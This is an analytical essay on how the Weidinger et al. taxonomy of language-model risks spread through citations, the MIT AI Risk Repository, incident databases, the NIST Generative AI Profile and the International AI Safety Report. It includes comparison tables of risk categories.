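On 21 November 2025, Slattery and colleagues collected Google Scholar citation counts for the documents in their database. The 2021 report had 1,106 citations, the most of any document with a count, and the 2022 paper had 668. The 2023 revision had 139, compared with 194 for Shelby and colleagues and 126 for Solaiman and colleagues. Seven reports by companies and other organisations had no count because Google Scholar did not index them.

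The 2021 report's lead is partly due to its age. It ranked fourth by citations per year, with 277, behind three newer works, two of them about ChatGPT. The counts for the three versions can't be added together, because many authors cite more than one. Most importantly, citation counts show how many works mention the taxonomy, not how many use it.

Many of the mentions are routine. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, begin their review of AI risk taxonomies with the 2022 paper and go on to the Repository. They say the 2022 paper lists 21 risks, which is the total in its abstract, but its body lists 20, so they may have relied on the abstract. They used a taxonomy from IBM for their own experiments on how doctors, patients and others see the same risk differently.

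*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists Weidinger et al. first among taxonomies limited to one type of AI or one field of use. It discusses the Repository separately, among the general taxonomies, and does not mention there that the Repository grew out of Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy. Weidinger et al. has become a standard first reference on language models, and the Repository is credited with covering AI as a whole.

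Even authors who make serious use of the taxonomy can confuse its versions. Rao and colleagues call it one of the most widely used taxonomies and credit the 2022 paper with areas such as "human autonomy and integrity" and "information and safety". Those names come from the 2023 revision, which Rao and colleagues correctly cite elsewhere as the version they used for their own coding. They also say the Repository extended the 2021 report, but it started from the 2022 paper.

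The mistake is harmless in itself, but it means that the year in a citation is poor evidence of which version an author used.

### Spread through the Repository's labels

Rao and colleagues used both the 2023 revision and the Repository's Domain Taxonomy to classify the risks that developers report in model cards, the documents that describe their AI models. Of the roughly 460,000 model cards they examined on the sharing platform Hugging Face, only 2,672 had a risk section that wasn't a copy of another. They extracted 2,863 risks from these sections. They found that developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and safety, while the researchers whose frameworks make up the Repository paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in reported incidents.

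Other projects use the Repository's categories without drawing directly on Weidinger et al. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, labels incidents with the Repository's classifications. Zhang and colleagues took the seven domains for their dataset, RiskNet, from the AI Incident Database. They grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and had a language model label each one.

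By this stage the origin of the categories is hard to see. Zhang and colleagues attribute the scheme to "MIT Media Lab", although the Repository comes from a different MIT group, FutureTech, and they count 25 subdomains instead of 24. Their description of the labels does not mention Weidinger et al., and a citation count for the 2022 paper would miss this kind of influence.

The most common label in RiskNet, at 19.8% of incidents, is lack of capability or robustness, which Slattery and colleagues added to the original 2022 taxonomy. The next three labels all derive from that taxonomy: cyberattacks and weapons, fraud and manipulation, and false information. These shares are rough, because the language model that labelled the dataset had an average F1 score of only 0.37 across the subdomains on test incidents. F1 falls when a model misses correct labels or applies wrong ones, and a perfect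 score is 1.

Some organisations link their own risk lists to the Repository instead of adopting its categories. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the company's software for managing AI risks, shows an entry for evasion attacks, in which someone slightly alters a model's input to make it give a wrong answer. The entry is tagged with subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities, another category the Repository added.

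In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) similarly match the audit categories of the auditing company Eticas to 18 outside frameworks, including the Repository but not the Weidinger taxonomy. They treat leaks of personal data as an exact match for the Repository's privacy subdomain, which combines two risks from Weidinger et al. (2022).

Such a match makes it easier to compare an Eticas audit with other work that uses the Repository's labels. It is only weak evidence that Eticas borrowed the category, because Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they developed their taxonomy from their own audits, and any AI auditor would probably test for leaks of personal data.

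## The NIST Profile and the International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

Unlike the Repository's creators, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not name a starting point for its 2024 list of generative AI risks, so the evidence of influence has to come from the list's citations and wording. These show that NIST used specific points from the Weidinger taxonomy, which is the middle grade of evidence, but not that it took its categories from there.

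The International AI Safety Report covers many of the same risks as Weidinger et al., but this overlap is weak evidence of influence. A 2018 report by the insurer Allianz, published three years before the taxonomy, overlaps with it to a similar degree.

### Twelve risks in the NIST Profile

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (the NIST Profile). It applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. President Biden had requested it in an executive order, but organisations can choose whether to follow it.

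The Profile defines 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them, each tagged with the risks it addresses. For example, NIST recommends that before developers build a highly capable model, they write a plan for testing whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. NIST tags this action "CBRN Information or Capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) and "Information Security". A company that looks up actions by risk will therefore find no tag for a risk that NIST left off the list.

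The table matches the 12 risks by content to the areas of the 2021 taxonomy. NIST does not make these matches itself.

| Risk in the NIST Profile | Closest area in 2021 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Malicious Uses | The 2021 list mentions weapons only alongside code for cyberattacks |
| Confabulation | Misinformation Harms | Includes answers that contradict the prompt or each other |
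| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity; Misinformation Harms | Combines toxic language with encouragement of crime or self-harm |
| Data Privacy | Information Hazards | Adds the use of personal data for training without consent |
| Environmental Impacts | Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms | Counts training as well as operation |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity | Adds output that is too uniform |
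| Human-AI Configuration | Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Adds unjustified distrust of AI and emotional entanglement with it |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation Harms; Malicious Uses | Combines accidental and deliberate falsehoods |
| Information Security | Malicious Uses | Adds attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual Property | Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms; Information Hazards | Focuses on copyright and similar rights, and includes trade secrets |
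| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | None | Mostly concerns images, which the 2021 report excluded |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | None | Concerns parts that come from other suppliers |

The value chain entry is the clearest addition, since Weidinger et al. had no equivalent. Companies often build AI products from datasets, models and software libraries that other organisations made. If one of these has a fault, the company may not be able to tell which, and its customers may not know who is responsible.

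Homogenization is also new. NIST warns that many products may inherit the same flaw from one underlying model. It also describes "model collapse", in which a model trained too heavily on AI-generated data stops producing the less common kinds of content in the original data.

Much of what the Profile omits comes from the taxonomy's sixth area. It has no entry for job losses, worse jobs or unequal access to AI's benefits. NIST mentions effects on "labor markets, and the creative economies" as examples of risks that extend beyond a single system, but only intellectual property became a category. The Profile also has no entry for surveillance or censorship, which Weidinger et al. listed under Malicious Uses.

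NIST's stated scope explains some of these gaps. The agency focused on risks that already had empirical evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. In the Weidinger taxonomy's terms, this scope favours observed risks over anticipated ones. NIST noted in a footnote that few studies had examined generative AI's effect on the labour market.

But NIST did not apply the rule consistently. Its entry on CBRN weapons begins with what AI may make possible in the future, although the studies it cites had found that language models of the time gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine could. Perhaps NIST included the risk because of its severity, since the Profile defines risk as combining an event's likelihood and its consequences. By that standard, an unlikely attack that could kill many people may deserve more attention than a common but minor error.

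### What NIST took from Weidinger et al.

The Profile's reference list has just over 100 entries, including the 2021 report, the 2022 paper and the 2023 revision. In its descriptions of the 12 risks, NIST cites them at four points:

- the 2021 report, among sources on false and dangerous output
- the 2022 paper under data privacy, apparently for the point that a model's guess about a person can do harm even when it is wrong
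- the 2022 paper under intellectual property, apparently for generated work that resembles protected work without strictly copying it
- the 2023 revision under information integrity, probably for the point that false content can erode public trust

The two citations of the 2022 paper are the most informative because each supports a specific idea. The privacy entry also echoes the wording of the 2021 taxonomy. NIST writes that models may "leak, generate, or correctly infer sensitive information", and the taxonomy has a risk called "leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". Most writers would just say "infer", so the word "correctly" suggests borrowing.

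Shelby et al., whom NIST cites in the sentence after the privacy citation, had used the same two points from the 2022 paper a year earlier. NIST's staff may have found the points there rather than by reading Weidinger et al. closely. The echo of "correctly infer" makes direct use more likely, but NIST may have drawn on either paper or both.

The Profile's structure, however, differs from that of Weidinger et al.'s taxonomy. NIST does not use the six areas as headings, and it splits some risks that Weidinger et al. grouped together and combines others that they separated. For example, Weidinger et al. sorted false content by intent, while NIST has one entry for systems that produce false content and another for the spread of false content through society, whether intended or not.

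### The AI Action Plan

The Profile's categories could change for reasons unrelated to research. According to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised framework as in progress.

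The instruction does not seem to have changed the Profile. According to NIST, the instruction names the general framework, to which the Profile is a companion. In June 2026, NIST's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 Profile and mentioned no new version.

If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile, the entry on information integrity, which cites the 2023 revision, would probably change the most. The agency might also cut its advice to recruit demographically diverse teams to look for flaws in AI systems. The entry on environmental impacts might stay if NIST read the instruction literally, because it discusses energy and carbon emissions without mentioning climate change.

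Such cuts would make the Profile look less like the Weidinger taxonomy, but would not be evidence that NIST never drew on it. The 2024 text is therefore the better version for tracing influence.

### The Safety Report's three groups

When NIST does credit another document for a way of grouping its risks, that document is the Safety Report. In a footnote, NIST suggests that organisations could sort the 12 risks into three groups, "derived in part" from the interim edition of 2024:

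- *technical risks, or malfunctions*: confabulation, dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, value chain problems, and bias and homogenization
- *misuse by humans*: CBRN weapons, data privacy, human-AI configuration, obscene content, information integrity and information security
- *ecosystem or societal risks*, also called systemic risks: data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property

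This arrangement groups risks by how a harm comes about, whereas most of the six areas in the Weidinger taxonomy are defined by the kind of harm. Weidinger et al. gave privacy one area, for example, but NIST puts it in all three groups. A model may reveal someone's address by accident, or a stalker may use the model to find it. Human-AI configuration fits this arrangement less well. NIST files it under misuse, although people who rely too much on a chatbot usually mean no harm.

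Of the six areas, only Malicious Uses would carry over more or less intact. This is weak evidence of influence because the category is so common.

The Safety Report also has a different purpose from the Weidinger taxonomy. The countries that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the UK, commissioned it to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of these systems. More than 100 experts contributed. Its advisory panel had members nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The experts had full discretion over the content, so no single government could order a topic's removal, as the White House did with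 NIST's framework.

The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its purpose is to give decision-makers evidence. Such a report can reasonably give more space to risks where the evidence is changing, so brief coverage of an older risk would not mean that its writers had dismissed that risk.

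### Comparing what the frameworks cover

The Repository's team recorded which of its 24 subdomains each document covers, so the documents can be roughly compared. The team found 13 of them in the 2022 version of the Weidinger taxonomy. The table compares five later documents with those 13 subdomains.

| Document | Subdomains covered | Shared with Weidinger et al. (2022) | In Weidinger et al. only | In the later document only |
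|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby et al. (2023) | 10 | 9 | Toxic content; cyberattacks and weapons; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort | Loss of human agency |
| Solaiman et al. (2023) | 9 | 8 | False information; disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud; overreliance | Loss of human agency |
| NIST Profile (2024) | 10 | 9 | Unequal performance; fraud; unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and job quality | Lack of transparency |
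| Safety Report (2024) | 11 | 10 | Toxic content; unequal performance; false information | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Safety Report (2025) | 11 | 9 | Toxic content; unequal performance; false information; overreliance | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |

Each later document shares at least eight subdomains with Weidinger et al. and adds only one or two, which may look like strong evidence of influence. The two editions of the Safety Report differ slightly, as the 2025 edition omits overreliance and adds lack of capability or robustness. Both editions include AI systems that pursue their own goals, a risk outside the scope of the original taxonomy.

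### Why overlap does not prove descent

The Domain Taxonomy is not a neutral measure, because the Repository's team built it from the 2022 paper. The risks in that paper have their own subdomains, while a new kind of risk may be counted under a broad one. For example, the NIST Profile's entries on value chains, uniform output and intimate images go beyond the 2022 list, as does its material on attacks against AI systems, but the table lists only one addition for the Profile, lack of transparency.

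The coding is also coarse, and it exaggerates omissions as well as hiding additions. NIST's definition of harmful bias explicitly includes systems that perform worse for some groups or languages, but the coders did not mark the Profile for unequal performance. They seem to have given each of NIST's 12 risks one label, and they put the entry on bias under unfair discrimination. Similarly, Shelby and colleagues discuss damage to creative economies, and Solaiman and colleagues discuss misinformation and overreliance, but the coders marked neither document for these subjects. The loss of overreliance from the 2025 Safety Report may therefore reflect a change in its headings more than in its content.

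Documents can also resemble each other because they draw on the same research. NIST compares the carbon emissions from training one language model to 300 round trips by air between San Francisco and New York. Weidinger et al. made a very similar comparison in 2022, to about 300 round trips between London and New York. NIST, however, cites a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues for its comparison. It also directly cites work on models that memorise their training data by Carlini and colleagues, a research group on which Weidinger et al. had relied.

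Documents too old to have borrowed from the taxonomy provide a further check. The Repository includes five from before 2021. The coders marked the Allianz report for seven subdomains, six of which are among the 13 in Weidinger et al. That share, 86%, is close to the NIST Profile's 90% and higher than the 2025 Safety Report's 82%. The other four documents overlap much less, from none of five subdomains to four of seven. The two with the least overlap, by Yampolskiy and by Everitt and colleagues, are mainly about technical safety. A high share may therefore show only that a document deals with AI's effects on society, as the Allianz report did in 2018.
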